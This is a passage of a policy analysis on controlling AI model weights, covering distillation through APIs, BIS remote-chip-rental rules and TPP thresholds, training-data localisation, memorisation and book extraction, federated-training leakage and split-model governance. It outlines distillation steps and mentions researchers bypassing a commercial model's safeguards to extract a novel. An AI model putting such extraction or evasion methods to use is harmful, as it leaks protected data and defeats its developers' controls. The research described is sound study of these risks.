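The government could also base an argument on distillation. If a customer can train a rival model on Fable's answers, access to Fable may in time amount to much the same thing as having the model itself. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run and people can barely read. Giving a foreigner in the United States object code is not a deemed export, even though a patient engineer can use it to reconstruct something like the source code. If that possibility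 doesn't count as releasing the source code, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should count as releasing a model.

The comparison is persuasive for foreigners inside the United States but isn't conclusive for customers abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export. For those customers, a simpler and stronger argument is that they receive neither source code nor object code.

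| What happens | Is it an export under the rules as of June 2026? |
|---|---|
| The developer sends a copy of the weights to a data centre in Brazil | Yes, though whether it needs a licence depends on the controls in force |
| A foreign employee in California works directly with the weights | Probably a deemed export, if the rules control the weights |
| A customer in Brazil sends prompts and reads the answers | Probably not |
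| An answer to that customer contains controlled technology | Arguably, but only that answer |

The government's case was therefore strongest against Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of the people it most needed to fix the fault. Rozenshtein warns that such a control would also make it hard for American developers to recruit abroad.

Sanctions law was another possible basis. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so officials would not have had to prove that anything was released. But the main sanctions statute bars controls on "informational materials", a protection for free expression that Legion also invoked in its complaint. The Commerce Department also can't simply use the Treasury's powers, because they come from a different statute.

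Under the existing rules, the objectors have the stronger argument about ordinary customers. But those rules may not protect such customers for long, since BIS can rewrite its own definitions and Congress can widen them. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a procedure for any power to switch off models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for something similar days before the letter arrived, arguing that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism.

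### Copying abilities through distillation

Whatever its place in export law, distillation is a practical problem for any storage limit. A company abroad that wanted some of Fable's skill at programming might go about it like this:

1. It collects a large number of programming problems and sends them to Fable, probably through many accounts so that no single one attracts attention.
2. It saves the answers and throws away those that fail, for instance by running the programs.
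3. It trains its own model to produce the saved answers when given the same problems.

An answer carries less information than the model had when it wrote it. At each step, a language model gives every possible next word a probability. If the teacher (the model being copied) gives word *i* the probability *p*ᵢ, and the student gives it *q*ᵢ, training can adjust the student to make this sum as small as possible:

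−Σ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ

The sum is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. But a customer normally sees only the word the teacher outputs, not the probabilities, so distillation through an API takes a lot of answers. If the teacher gave "fever" 60% and "infection" 30%, then output "fever", the student would learn from that answer only that "fever" was right. It would need many similar answers to learn that "infection" was also likely.

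Ten million answers at four kilobytes each come to only 40 gigabytes, a twenty-fifth of the size of a one-terabyte model. Transferring them would take about a week even at 63 kilobytes a second, the Diffusion Rule's limit on general connections to a model of that size. Interfaces that only answered questions, which are the ones a distiller uses, could go faster.

Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have extracted abilities from its models by systematically querying them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making this claim, but the claim is plausible because the method is simple.

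Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, gives a company some of the original model's abilities, mostly those its prompts covered, but not the original weights. The company also needs a decent model of its own to start from and the chips to train it. A thief with the weights would have all of the original's abilities without having to train anything. Limits on where weights are stored therefore still protect something valuable, even if distillation is common.

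The student model belongs to whoever trained it, and they can keep it wherever they like. If the American government later shut down the original, the student would keep running. The developer can defend against this copying only while the questioning is going on. Wherever the weights are kept, it can limit how many questions a customer may ask, and look for and close groups of accounts that behave alike.

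### Renting chips in another country

Until late 2026, export controls on chips had a similar gap. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, another country under an American arms embargo, or Macau, even if the chips are shipped elsewhere. Quartz (2026) reported doubts about whether Chinese AI companies had bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. In guidance of 31 May, BIS (2026) confirmed that the requirement predated the Diffusion Rule and still applied. The guidance did not require honest data-centre operators to stop using chips they already had.

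A company from Beijing that needed a licence to buy 5,000 chips for a building in Kuala Lumpur could rent, without a licence, 5,000 identical chips in the same building from a Malaysian owner, because BIS regarded computing power as a service.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, closes much of this gap. Under the new 15 CFR 744.24, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the centre will provide companies from embargoed countries or Macau with computing power of more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. BIS decides applications case by case, so the rule doesn't ban such rentals outright.

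The rule still treats the movement of the chip, not remote access to it, as the export, but the licence now depends on who will use the chip remotely. This lets BIS keep part of its 2009 position and avoids most of the difficulty the June order had over whether anything had been released.

If a data centre in Malaysia bought its chips to serve local banks and then rents them to a Chinese AI company, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use, even though no chip has moved. Morrison Foerster explains that this applies even to an operator that had no part in the original export. The law firm also says some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals are contestable.

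The new section appears not to cover a chip that never leaves the United States, because nobody has exported it. If so, the Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia, where American officials can inspect the building that houses them.

### How many chips the threshold allows

BIS introduced total processing performance, or TPP, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It measures how fast a chip calculates, adjusted for how precise the numbers are:

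TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

A chip that does 100 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 1,600. If it does 200 trillion a second on 8-bit numbers, which are half as long, the answer is the same. Nvidia's published speeds give these results:

| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
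| H100 or H200 | 989 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | about 333 |

Nvidia often advertises speeds twice as high by assuming that the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero, but TPP excludes this speedup. The table's figure for the H100 also fits Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, which equates a TPP of 790,000,000 with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or about 15,800 per chip.

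A stock of 760 H100s is very small for training a frontier model. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, the chips would take more than ten years to do the 10^26 operations at which the Diffusion Rule's control on weights began. But they could run 47 copies of a finished model with a trillion one-byte weights at once, since each copy fits on 16 H100s. The threshold therefore works much better against training than against the use of a model that a company already has.

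BIS adds up the computing power of linked data centres, meaning sites that work as a single whole by sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data between them. Otherwise an operator could avoid the licence requirement by dividing a large cluster among several buildings. Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s at each of three sites. If the sites are linked, their total processing performance (TPP) is about 33 million and the suppliers need a licence, but if the sites are unrelated, each counts separately at about 11 million and no licence is needed.

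Training one large model across three unconnected sites would be awkward because training needs fast links between chips, but the sites would be fine for answering customers' questions. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves these customers from the rest.

### Why headquarters and not location

A test based on the data centre's location would not have served the rule's purpose, though it would have been easier to apply. It would have treated a German carmaker and a Chinese AI laboratory alike if both rented chips in Kuala Lumpur. By restricting that location, BIS would have hurt the carmaker, while the laboratory could have moved its work to Jakarta or Dublin. A test based on where the customer's staff log in would have been little better, since the laboratory could have hired a few engineers in Singapore.

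A company can change its login more easily than its headquarters. BIS already applied a headquarters test to chip buyers, and extending it to tenants means that a company is subject to the same test whether it buys or rents. BIS also tells suppliers to check direct and indirect ownership, so a subsidiary with a Singaporean name doesn't count as Singaporean if its ultimate parent is in Shenzhen.

The test still covers some companies that BIS probably isn't worried about. Volvo Cars designs its vehicles in Sweden, but its main owner is Geely, a Chinese group. If Geely counts as Volvo's ultimate parent, a cloud company in Stockholm might need a licence to rent Volvo a few hundred of the newest chips for crash simulations.

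The headquarters test also misses some companies that BIS would like to catch. A Chinese founder can set up a new parent company in Singapore, move the senior managers there and keep most of the researchers in Beijing. If the ownership really has changed, the company may pass the test even though the same people are doing the same work. The location of a tenant's headquarters also doesn't show whether the tenant intends to pass its computing time on to somebody else.

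### Exceptions and doubts about enforcement

The new section does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that online shops and social media companies show their users. BIS says these don't pose the same threat to national security. But recommenders and language models run on the same chips, so an operator has to know what its tenant is doing with them to tell whether the exemption applies. Cloud companies generally try not to look at what their tenants run, and confidential computing is meant to prevent them from seeing it. A tenant could offer attestation of the program it runs, but many operators will probably settle for a written promise.

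Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. After that, those that keep serving them without one risk future export restrictions.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. This requirement applies whoever the data centre's tenants are. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. Because of the exemption, the programmer's employer in São Paulo may find it easier to rent chips from an American cloud company than from a Brazilian one.

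Enforcement depends heavily on what suppliers know. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is very probable, so a supplier can't protect itself just by not asking. But a chip may pass through several companies before it reaches its final user, and each can truthfully say that it checked its own customer. BIS has removed the usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of American parts, which was a common way around the controls, so chips built into a foreign-made server are still covered.

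BIS could ask for better information. When it opened the way for some chip sales to China in January 2026, it required applicants to list remote users located in, or with parent companies in, China, Russia and several other countries (Federal Register, 2026). The buyer also had to screen its customers. Inspectors can check these lists, but a front company that lies about its owners will also give false information for the list.

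According to BIS, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this rule, not the agency. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had never seen that before. It may not matter, but an agency usually enforces a rule better when its own specialists have worked out how to detect breaches.

BIS evidently expects to need other governments' help. It threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls, and it could blacklist companies there. Malaysia has a reason to cooperate if it wants more data centres, but it also earns money from the Chinese tenants it would have to investigate.

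The rule has already had effects, although no prosecution is known. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule came out, according to a summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Nvidia reportedly told its partners to stop shipping AI servers to four countries in Southeast Asia, and banks put related loans on hold. Some of these effects must come from the new licences for those countries rather than the limit on remote access, so the total is a poor measure of how many Chinese tenants have lost access to their chips.

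SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train more of their models at home and run them abroad. That would fit the threshold, which allows dozens of copies of a large model at each unconnected site. The laboratories would also have to send more weights out of China, and under the Chinese government's draft of October 2026, developers of the largest models might need its permission.

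## Where training data may be kept

A laboratory that rents chips in another country has to get its training data to them. A government could try to prevent that by requiring the data to stay in its own country. But such a rule keeps data from foreign developers only if nobody abroad has a copy, and much of a typical training corpus is already held abroad.

### Four kinds of training data

**Public web text** makes up most of a large language model's corpus. Common Crawl, an American non-profit, has been copying web pages since 2008 and lets anyone download the copies. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, offers a cleaned selection of these pages, totalling about 15 trillion word fragments. Developers in Beijing and Paris can already have copies of all this, so a rule that kept it in the United States would exclude nobody. A rule for future web pages would work only if their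 owners also stopped foreigners from reading them.

**Licensed works** include books, news archives and photographs. A publisher can refuse to license them to a foreign developer, but most are on sale around the world and pirate libraries have copies of many, so a residency rule would mostly inconvenience developers that respect copyright. American developers have used pirate libraries too, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from such libraries.

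**Personal and government data** is a better candidate for localisation. A hospital's patient register or a ministry's tax records may not have been copied abroad, so a localisation rule could keep foreign developers from training on them, unless a thief or a data broker has already supplied a copy.

**Purpose-built data** is data that AI companies pay specialists to make. A lawyer might write out how she would draft a contract, for the model to imitate. Programmers might build a training environment, a simulated workplace in which the model attempts tasks and software grades the results. At first only the vendor and its customer have copies, so a rule could exclude others, but a single theft can give outsiders a copy. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* describes a breach at Mercor, a start-up worth about $10 billion that builds such data sets, and warns that American laboratories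 are rapidly losing the advantage that specialised data gives them.

Some data belongs to more than one of these groups. According to Sina's *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据，报价高达数十万美元* (2026), Mercor has been looking for failed or acquired start-ups willing to sell their code, emails, internal chats and recorded meetings for up to several hundred thousand dollars. These archives are valuable because outsiders have never seen them, but they are also full of former employees' personal data.

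### Laws that already apply to training

Localisation laws seldom mention AI training, but they usually apply to it, because a developer must copy data to the training computers and process it there. A rule that only requires a copy to stay in the country lets a company train abroad on a second copy. India's payment-data directive is much stricter in practice, because it limits foreign copies to one day, which is too short for a training run that takes three weeks. Under GDPR, a developer that sends Europeans' data to a training cluster in Virginia needs both a valid transfer route and a lawful reason to train on the data.

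The United States has a newer set of limits, which the Justice Department calls its data security programme. The department's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) took effect on 8 April 2025. It prohibits or restricts transactions that would give certain countries or people access to government-related data or bulk sensitive data about Americans. CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule* lists the countries as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba.

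The threshold for "bulk" data is lower when the data is more sensitive. The rule applies to the genomes of more than 100 Americans, the fingerprints or other biometric identifiers of more than 1,000, or the health or financial data of more than 10,000. Data counts towards these thresholds even if it is encrypted or names have been removed.

The programme doesn't require anyone to store data in the United States. An American company can keep patient records in Frankfurt, but it can't sell them to a laboratory in Shanghai, wherever they are stored. According to FTI Consulting's *The DOJ’s Data Security Program*, the restrictions also cover foreigners who work for a listed government or a covered company, and companies outside the six countries if "covered persons" own at least half of them. A company in Singapore with a Chinese majority owner would therefore face the same limits.

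Selling the data is prohibited. Hiring a covered company to label it is usually allowed, but only with security requirements, an independent audit each year and records kept for at least ten years. Constangy's *What the Sensitive Data Rule means for “bulk data”* gives October 2025 as the start of the audit requirement.

The rule's definition of sensitive personal data excludes information that doesn't relate to an individual, even if it is a trade secret. The rule therefore protects the medical records in a training corpus but generally not a lawyer's demonstration or a simulated workplace, even though these may be worth far more to a rival developer.

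### Selling expert data to Chinese laboratories

American companies sell training data to China. *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) names four that reportedly have Chinese laboratories as customers: Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing. Forbes estimates that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data firms. That figure covers data services in general, and *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that there is no separate estimate for training environments. For comparison, each leading AI laboratory was spending roughly $1 billion a year on such services in 2025, according to *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025).

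In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, published in September, Dagher (2026) proposed using existing American law to stop these sales. Dagher argues that Washington has focused on chips and ignored the companies that supply training data, the other main input to a model, even though China's own data industry is weak. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China also found that American firms were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models.

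Export-control law looks like a better basis for a ban than the Justice Department's programme, since it can cover technical information that isn't about individuals. Hovde had already urged BIS to monitor data companies, including foreign investment in them. But export rules mostly control technology needed to develop or use another controlled item, and model weights are no longer on the list of controlled items. BIS would probably have to add an entry for training data or send letters to individual companies, as it did with Anthropic in June. It would then have to explain how a controlled demonstration of contract drafting differs from a law textbook.

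Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, suggests the simpler penalty of denying government contracts to companies that work for Chinese laboratories. That would probably persuade vendors that do business with the Pentagon to stop, but not others.

Chinese state media have objected to forcing companies to cut ties. People's Daily Online's *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI devt* (2026) points out that one of the vendors earned only about 2% of its second-quarter revenue in China. Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that Mercor's head puts its Chinese clients at under 1% of revenue and denies helping anyone copy American models. These figures are a poor argument against a ban, because they suggest it would cost the sellers little and don't measure how much the data helps the buyers.

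The better objection to a ban is that Chinese laboratories can replace much of what they buy. Novaknown's *China's Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) describes platforms run by Alibaba and ByteDance that pay Chinese teachers, engineers, architects and writers 100 to 500 yuan per task to turn their work into training examples. In June the Chinese government called for more experts to do this. A ban would probably slow Chinese developers for a while. The delay would last longest for skills that are scarce in China, such as drafting American contracts, but these are of little concern to the Pentagon.

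Scale AI, which competes with Mercor and Surge and would benefit if they lost customers, supports tighter limits. In *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, Fenkell (2026) writes that Scale refuses to sell to Chinese laboratories and has turned down revenue as a result. He also welcomes the House committees' recommendation that Congress examine such sales.

A rule about where the data is stored would be easy to avoid, because the experts who produce it can work from anywhere. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win Chinese clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. If an office in Singapore hired experts in Manila and London, the finished data might never enter the United States. To stop sales to Chinese clients, a rule would have to cover what American companies and their subsidiaries may sell, and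 to whom.

### The hard drives in Malaysia

In early March 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. Huang and Lin (2025), in the Wall Street Journal report *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, write that the drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. Some retellings take this to mean 80 terabytes per drive, or 4.8 petabytes in all. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, where the engineers loaded the data to train a model.

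The company chose suitcases because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. That is plausible, since even the smaller figure, 80 terabytes, would take 74 days to send at 100 megabits per second. Its staff had spent more than eight weeks in China preparing the data and the training program, knowing that large changes would be hard to make later. The engineers went home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters, according to the Journal's account as quoted by the technology news site Slashdot. At the same speed, 400 gigabytes would take only about nine hours to send.

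Malaysia's government said in June that it was verifying the reports, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

Four things had to cross a border or change hands, and a different kind of rule applies to each:

| Movement | Rule that might apply | Would it have caught this case? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data from China to Malaysia | China's limits on exporting personal and "important" data | Only if the drives held enough data of those kinds |
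| Chips to the Malaysian data centre | US export controls on chips | Not if the owner could lawfully buy them |
| Use of the chips by a Chinese company | The US remote-access rule of November 2026 | Probably, if it had existed |
| Weights from Malaysia to China | The Diffusion Rule's control on weights | Almost certainly not |

The answer on remote access depends on the number of chips. If each server had eight H100s, a common arrangement, the company was renting 2,400 chips with a total processing performance of about 38 million, three times the later threshold. Those chips would have needed more than three years to train a model that reached the Diffusion Rule's threshold for weights, a threshold the government never enforced.

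That May, BIS warned that data-centre operators and Americans who support them may need a licence if they know that the chips will train models for a company based in China. But the warning relied on older controls against weapons and military-intelligence uses, so it was unclear how far it covered ordinary commercial training.

The data started in China and belonged to a Chinese company, so an American rule about where training data is stored would have made no difference unless some of the data was American. The Chinese government could have stopped the drives from leaving, but it had little reason to, since the model was coming back to China.

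### Whether a model contains its training data

If the drives had held patient records from a country with an exclusive-storage rule, the records would have left that country in the suitcases. It is harder to say whether any records would remain abroad if the company then deleted them from the Malaysian servers but left the trained model there. The same question arises when a hospital trains a model in Frankfurt and sends only the weights to Virginia. In both cases, the answer depends on whether the weights contain the records.

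A large language model can't contain all its training data, which can be dozens of times larger than its weights. But it can memorise parts of that data, and researchers have measured how much.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) used a test that works roughly as follows. The researchers give a model 50 word fragments from a book and calculate the probability that it will continue with exactly the next 50. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual fragments:

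*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

For *p* to reach one half, the model must assign each correct fragment a probability of about 98.6% on average, which is very unlikely unless it has memorised the passage. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, reached that level for about 42% of the first Harry Potter novel. The researchers could also rebuild nearly the whole book from its opening words. Most of the books they tested were memorised far less.

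Developers of closed-weight models try to block such copying, with mixed success. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four commercial models from 2025 by giving each the opening of a book and repeatedly asking it to continue. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced about 77% of the same novel nearly word for word. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced about 96%, but only after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced 4% before refusing to continue. The researchers tried only fourteen books and caution against drawing conclusions about other books or about which developer's models best resist extraction.

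Famous novels are close to the worst case for memorisation, because the web is full of copies and quotations of them. A patient record that occurs once among trillions of word fragments is much less likely to be stored in the weights. The risk is higher if a hospital fine-tunes a model on a small register and repeats the same records many times.

Before most of the evidence appeared, European privacy regulators disagreed about whether language models store personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that they don't. A model breaks text into fragments and learns how they relate to each other, and no fragment identifies anyone by itself. On this view, people have rights over a model's inputs and outputs, but storing the model isn't processing their data.

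The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, took a different position in Opinion 28/2024 that December, holding that regulators must judge each model separately. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of getting that data out, by attacking the model directly or by asking it questions, is insignificant, given all the means people are reasonably likely to use.

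The extraction experiments support the Board's view. The Hamburg argument would also imply that a digital copy of a novel doesn't contain the novel, because no single letter contains it. Under the Board's test, the Frankfurt hospital has to try to extract records from its model before sending the weights to Virginia. If it succeeds, sending the weights is a transfer of personal data. If the model is anonymous, GDPR doesn't restrict where it goes.

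The Board's test could also give different answers for different holders of the same file. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about coded comments that an EU agency had passed to Deloitte, that data can be personal for one holder but not for another who has no realistic way to identify anyone. This may matter for model weights, because a company that has them can try to extract personal data in ways that an API customer can't.

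The American programme reaches a similar result in a different way. In one of the Justice Department's examples, a company trains a chatbot on Americans' bulk health data and sells access to it worldwide, including to customers in listed countries. If the company knows or should know that the chatbot can reveal the health data when prompted, the Department treats the sale of access as a prohibited sale of the data itself, even if the company keeps both the data and the weights in the United States.

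Courts have so far dealt with whether a model contains copies of its training data mainly in copyright cases. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, against OpenAI. Simple prompts had made ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics of nine songs, and the court held that the model itself therefore contained copies of them. OpenAI said it disagreed with the ruling and was considering its next steps.

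A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled the other way in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a case about an image generator. Getty had dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that any of it took place in Britain. It argued instead that Stability had brought an infringing copy into the country by importing the trained model. The judge rejected this argument because the weights did not store Getty's photographs. She later gave Getty permission to appeal.

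The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the Munich court had evidence that the model before it could reproduce the works, while the London judge found that the weights in her case did not store any works. Neither decision binds a privacy regulator, but both suggest that a judge deciding whether localised data has left a country inside a model would consider what someone could extract from that particular model.

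### Training without moving the data

Federated training offers a way to train one model on data in several countries without collecting it in one place. McMahan and colleagues described the standard method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2017). Suppose hospitals in Frankfurt, Lyon and Madrid want to train a model together:

1. A central server sends each hospital a copy of the current model.
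2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own records for a while.
3. The hospitals send back their changed weights, but no records.
4. The server averages the results and starts again with the new model.

Hospitals with more records count for more. If hospital *k* has *n*ₖ of the *n* records and returns the weights *w*ₖ, the new weights are

*w* = Σ (*n*ₖ/*n*) *w*ₖ

If the hospitals have 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 records and return the values 2, 4 and 5 for one weight, its new value is 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.4.

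The records stay on the hospitals' disks, so the method complies with rules about where data is stored and with most rules about where it is processed. However, the updates can reveal the records. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) showed that someone who sees an update can sometimes reconstruct the images or text it was computed from.

In the simplest case, the server can recover a training input from a model update with one division. Part of a model multiplies an input *x* by a weight and adds an adjustable constant. When the model trains on a single record, the weight changes in proportion to *g* × *x*, where *g* measures the error, and the constant changes in proportion to *g*. If *x* is a patient's age and the two changes are 31 and 0.5, the server can work out that the patient is 31/0.5 = 62. When one update covers a thousand patients, their values are mixed together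 and this division no longer works, though more elaborate attacks sometimes do.

Hospitals can hide their individual updates by adding random numbers that cancel out. Frankfurt adds a large number to its update, Lyon subtracts the same number, and the server can compute only the correct total. The hospitals can also limit how much any one record changes the model and add noise to the result, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. The noise reduces memorisation, which federated training doesn't otherwise prevent. Without the noise, the finished model may contain recognisable records, and the Board's test applies to it as to any other model.

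Closed-weight frontier models present a more basic obstacle, because each hospital needs a full copy of the weights to train on its data locally. For a model with a trillion one-byte weights, sending and receiving them at 100 megabits per second would take almost two days per training round. Hospitals can shorten this by training and sending only a small add-on to the model, but they would still need the rest of the model on their own machines. A developer that keeps its weights private is unlikely to agree to this, and a rule that confined the weights to the United States would forbid it. Protected chips could prevent hospital staff from reading the weights, but a hospital in Frankfurt would still hold a copy outside the United States.

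## Where the comparison with data localisation holds and fails

Pessimists argue that limits on where model weights are kept will fail because weights are data and localisation laws failed to keep data in place. Optimists answer that those laws made some of the world's largest companies comply, and that frontier developers, which are also large companies, would comply too.

Optimists and pessimists can both cite real cases because they count different results as success. Optimists can point to India, which got the card networks to store payment data in the country, and pessimists to the Irish regulator's investigation of TikTok, which ran for over three years without finding the copies in China. But a limit on weights succeeds only if there is no copy outside the approved countries, and few localisation laws have attempted that. Russia's law allowed foreign copies for almost ten years, and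 GDPR still allows them on conditions, so a copy abroad doesn't show that either law failed. India's audits are the closest to a test of such a limit, but they could check only the databases that companies disclosed.

A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center argues that the CLOUD Act makes data localisation much less useful for protecting data from American police when an American company stores it. This is a common reason for calling localisation a failure. It would apply to a German rule that made American developers keep German customers' models in Germany, but not to an American rule that kept American weights in the United States, because the government that wrote that rule would also have legal power over the developer.

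It is true that weights are data, but so is a bank balance, and nobody gets rich by copying one. The comparison is only useful if weights share the features that localisation depends on. Both arguments rely on some view of these five premises:

1. There is a definite object to locate.
2. Somebody can check where it is.
3. Keeping it in place controls how people use it.
4. Somebody can repair a breach.
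5. The law can reach the people it binds, and they lose by disobeying.

| Premise | Personal data | Closed weights | Training corpora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definite object | Weak, because records change and spread | Strong, apart from variants and split models | Strong for purpose-built data, weak for web text |
| Location can be checked | Only for known copies | Only for known copies, but on far fewer machines | Only for known copies, and a foreign copy may be innocent |
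| Place controls use | Only if nobody can read it from abroad | Only against people who need their own copy | Only until somebody trains a model on it |
| Breach can be repaired | Sometimes | No | Not after somebody has trained on it |
| Law reaches those it binds | Large companies, but few small ones | Developers, but not thieves | Data vendors, but not everyone who copies web pages |

### Is there a definite object?

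A hospital's patient register changes every hour, and parts of it end up in logs, support requests and doctors' emails. Lawmakers have to decide which of these copies a localisation rule covers. China's vague category of "important data" shows how hard that is.

A closed model is easier to identify, since its weights stop changing when training ends. But developers rarely have just one version. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter attacksurfaceai, describes versions without safeguards for use in testing, versions that researchers have trained to misbehave, and versions with looser safeguards for trusted security experts. It recommends that developers keep an inventory, because some internal versions may never go through a safety evaluation. A rule that named only the version customers use would not cover the more dangerous ones.

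Anyone can also round the weights to fewer digits, which produces a smaller file that works nearly as well. The Bureau of Industry and Security anticipated this in the Diffusion Rule, which covered foreign-made models even after they had been fine-tuned or compressed. A rule on weights therefore has to define a model by what it was made from rather than by the exact contents of a file.

Purpose-built training data is about as definite an object as a set of weights, but public web text is not, because thousands of people can independently assemble nearly the same corpus from the same pages.

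### Weights split between two countries

A model can also work without being complete in any one country. Language models calculate in stages called layers. Suppose a developer puts the first half of a model's layers in Frankfurt and the second half in Virginia:

1. The computers in Frankfurt run a question through their layers and send the resulting numbers to Virginia.
2. The computers in Virginia run those numbers through the remaining layers, choose the next word fragment and send it back.
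3. They repeat this for every fragment of the answer.

If a model's weights are split between data centres in two countries, neither country has a working model, and either can stop the model from running by refusing to take part. Splitting an encryption key gives a similar veto but leaves a complete encrypted copy of the model in one place. With split weights, an inspector could search both data centres and find only half a model in each. Lawmakers could still regulate the halves. The Diffusion Rule covered any value that a model had learned in training, so a developer would probably have needed the same authorisation to send half the weights to Frankfurt as to send all of them.

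The arrangement would be slow. A signal takes at least 65 milliseconds to go from Frankfurt to Virginia and back, so one user would get at most about 15 word fragments a second. An answer of 500 fragments would take more than half a minute. A doctor might accept that delay for a summary, but a programmer who gave the model a day's work probably wouldn't.

The security of a split model depends on how hard it is to replace the missing half. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, using small models that recognised photographs or played video games. They trained each model, replaced one part of it with random numbers, and measured how much more training it took to restore the original performance. In many cases, it took about 40% as much training as the original. Partial recovery often took much less, especially in networks with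 shortcuts that let information skip layers, which modern language models also have.

The type and position of the missing part mattered more than the number of weights in it, which made little difference, so a small part might be enough for a veto. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an internationally monitored data centre could run as little as one layer of a model, while unmonitored computers elsewhere did most of the computation.

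If the 40% figure applied to a model that took 10^26 operations to train, 30,000 H100 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, could replace the missing part in about 39 days. Sixteen would need almost 200 years. Splitting a model would therefore protect it much better from a criminal gang than from a government with its own AI industry.

The figure may well be wrong for a frontier model. Martic and colleagues thought that much faster retraining methods probably exist. But they removed only one part at a time and assumed that the attacker had all the training data, which a developer would try to keep secret. The most dangerous attacker might be the partner itself, because the operators in Frankfurt would see the numbers that went to Virginia and the words that came back whenever a customer used the model, and they could train a replacement to imitate the missing half.

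*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) found relatively little research on splitting models for shared control. Some forms of encryption let several parties run a model jointly with stronger guarantees, but Martic and colleagues put the computational overhead at more than 24 times for one method and more than 1,000 times for another.

*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) describes a cheaper design in which the provider keeps all the weights and the customer's protected environment does only the steps that don't use them. This would keep the hospital's prompts private at competitive speed, but it would not give Germany a veto, because the developer would still have the whole model.

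### Can anyone check where it is?

No test can prove that a file has no other copies, whether it contains patient records or model weights. But a copy found in an unapproved location is much stronger evidence of a violation if it is a closed model. If an investigator finds a developer's closed weights on an unapproved server in Shenzhen, somebody has broken the rule. A German patient's record found in Virginia may have come from the patient's own email, and a Beijing laboratory that holds the same web pages as a developer's training set may have downloaded them directly from Common Crawl.

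A developer also has a realistic chance of listing everyone who has had access to its weights since training. Nobody could do this for a patient's name and address, which clinics, employers, insurers and shops all keep. Even for weights, the list may have gaps, because developers let outsiders test their models. According to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, the British defence think tank RUSI found no common framework for granting or revoking this access. Without one, an evaluator's password may still work long after the evaluation.

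A competent thief won't let an investigator near the server, so checks mostly catch carelessness. A government worried about foreign intelligence agencies has to rely on preventing copying.

### Does keeping it in place control its use?

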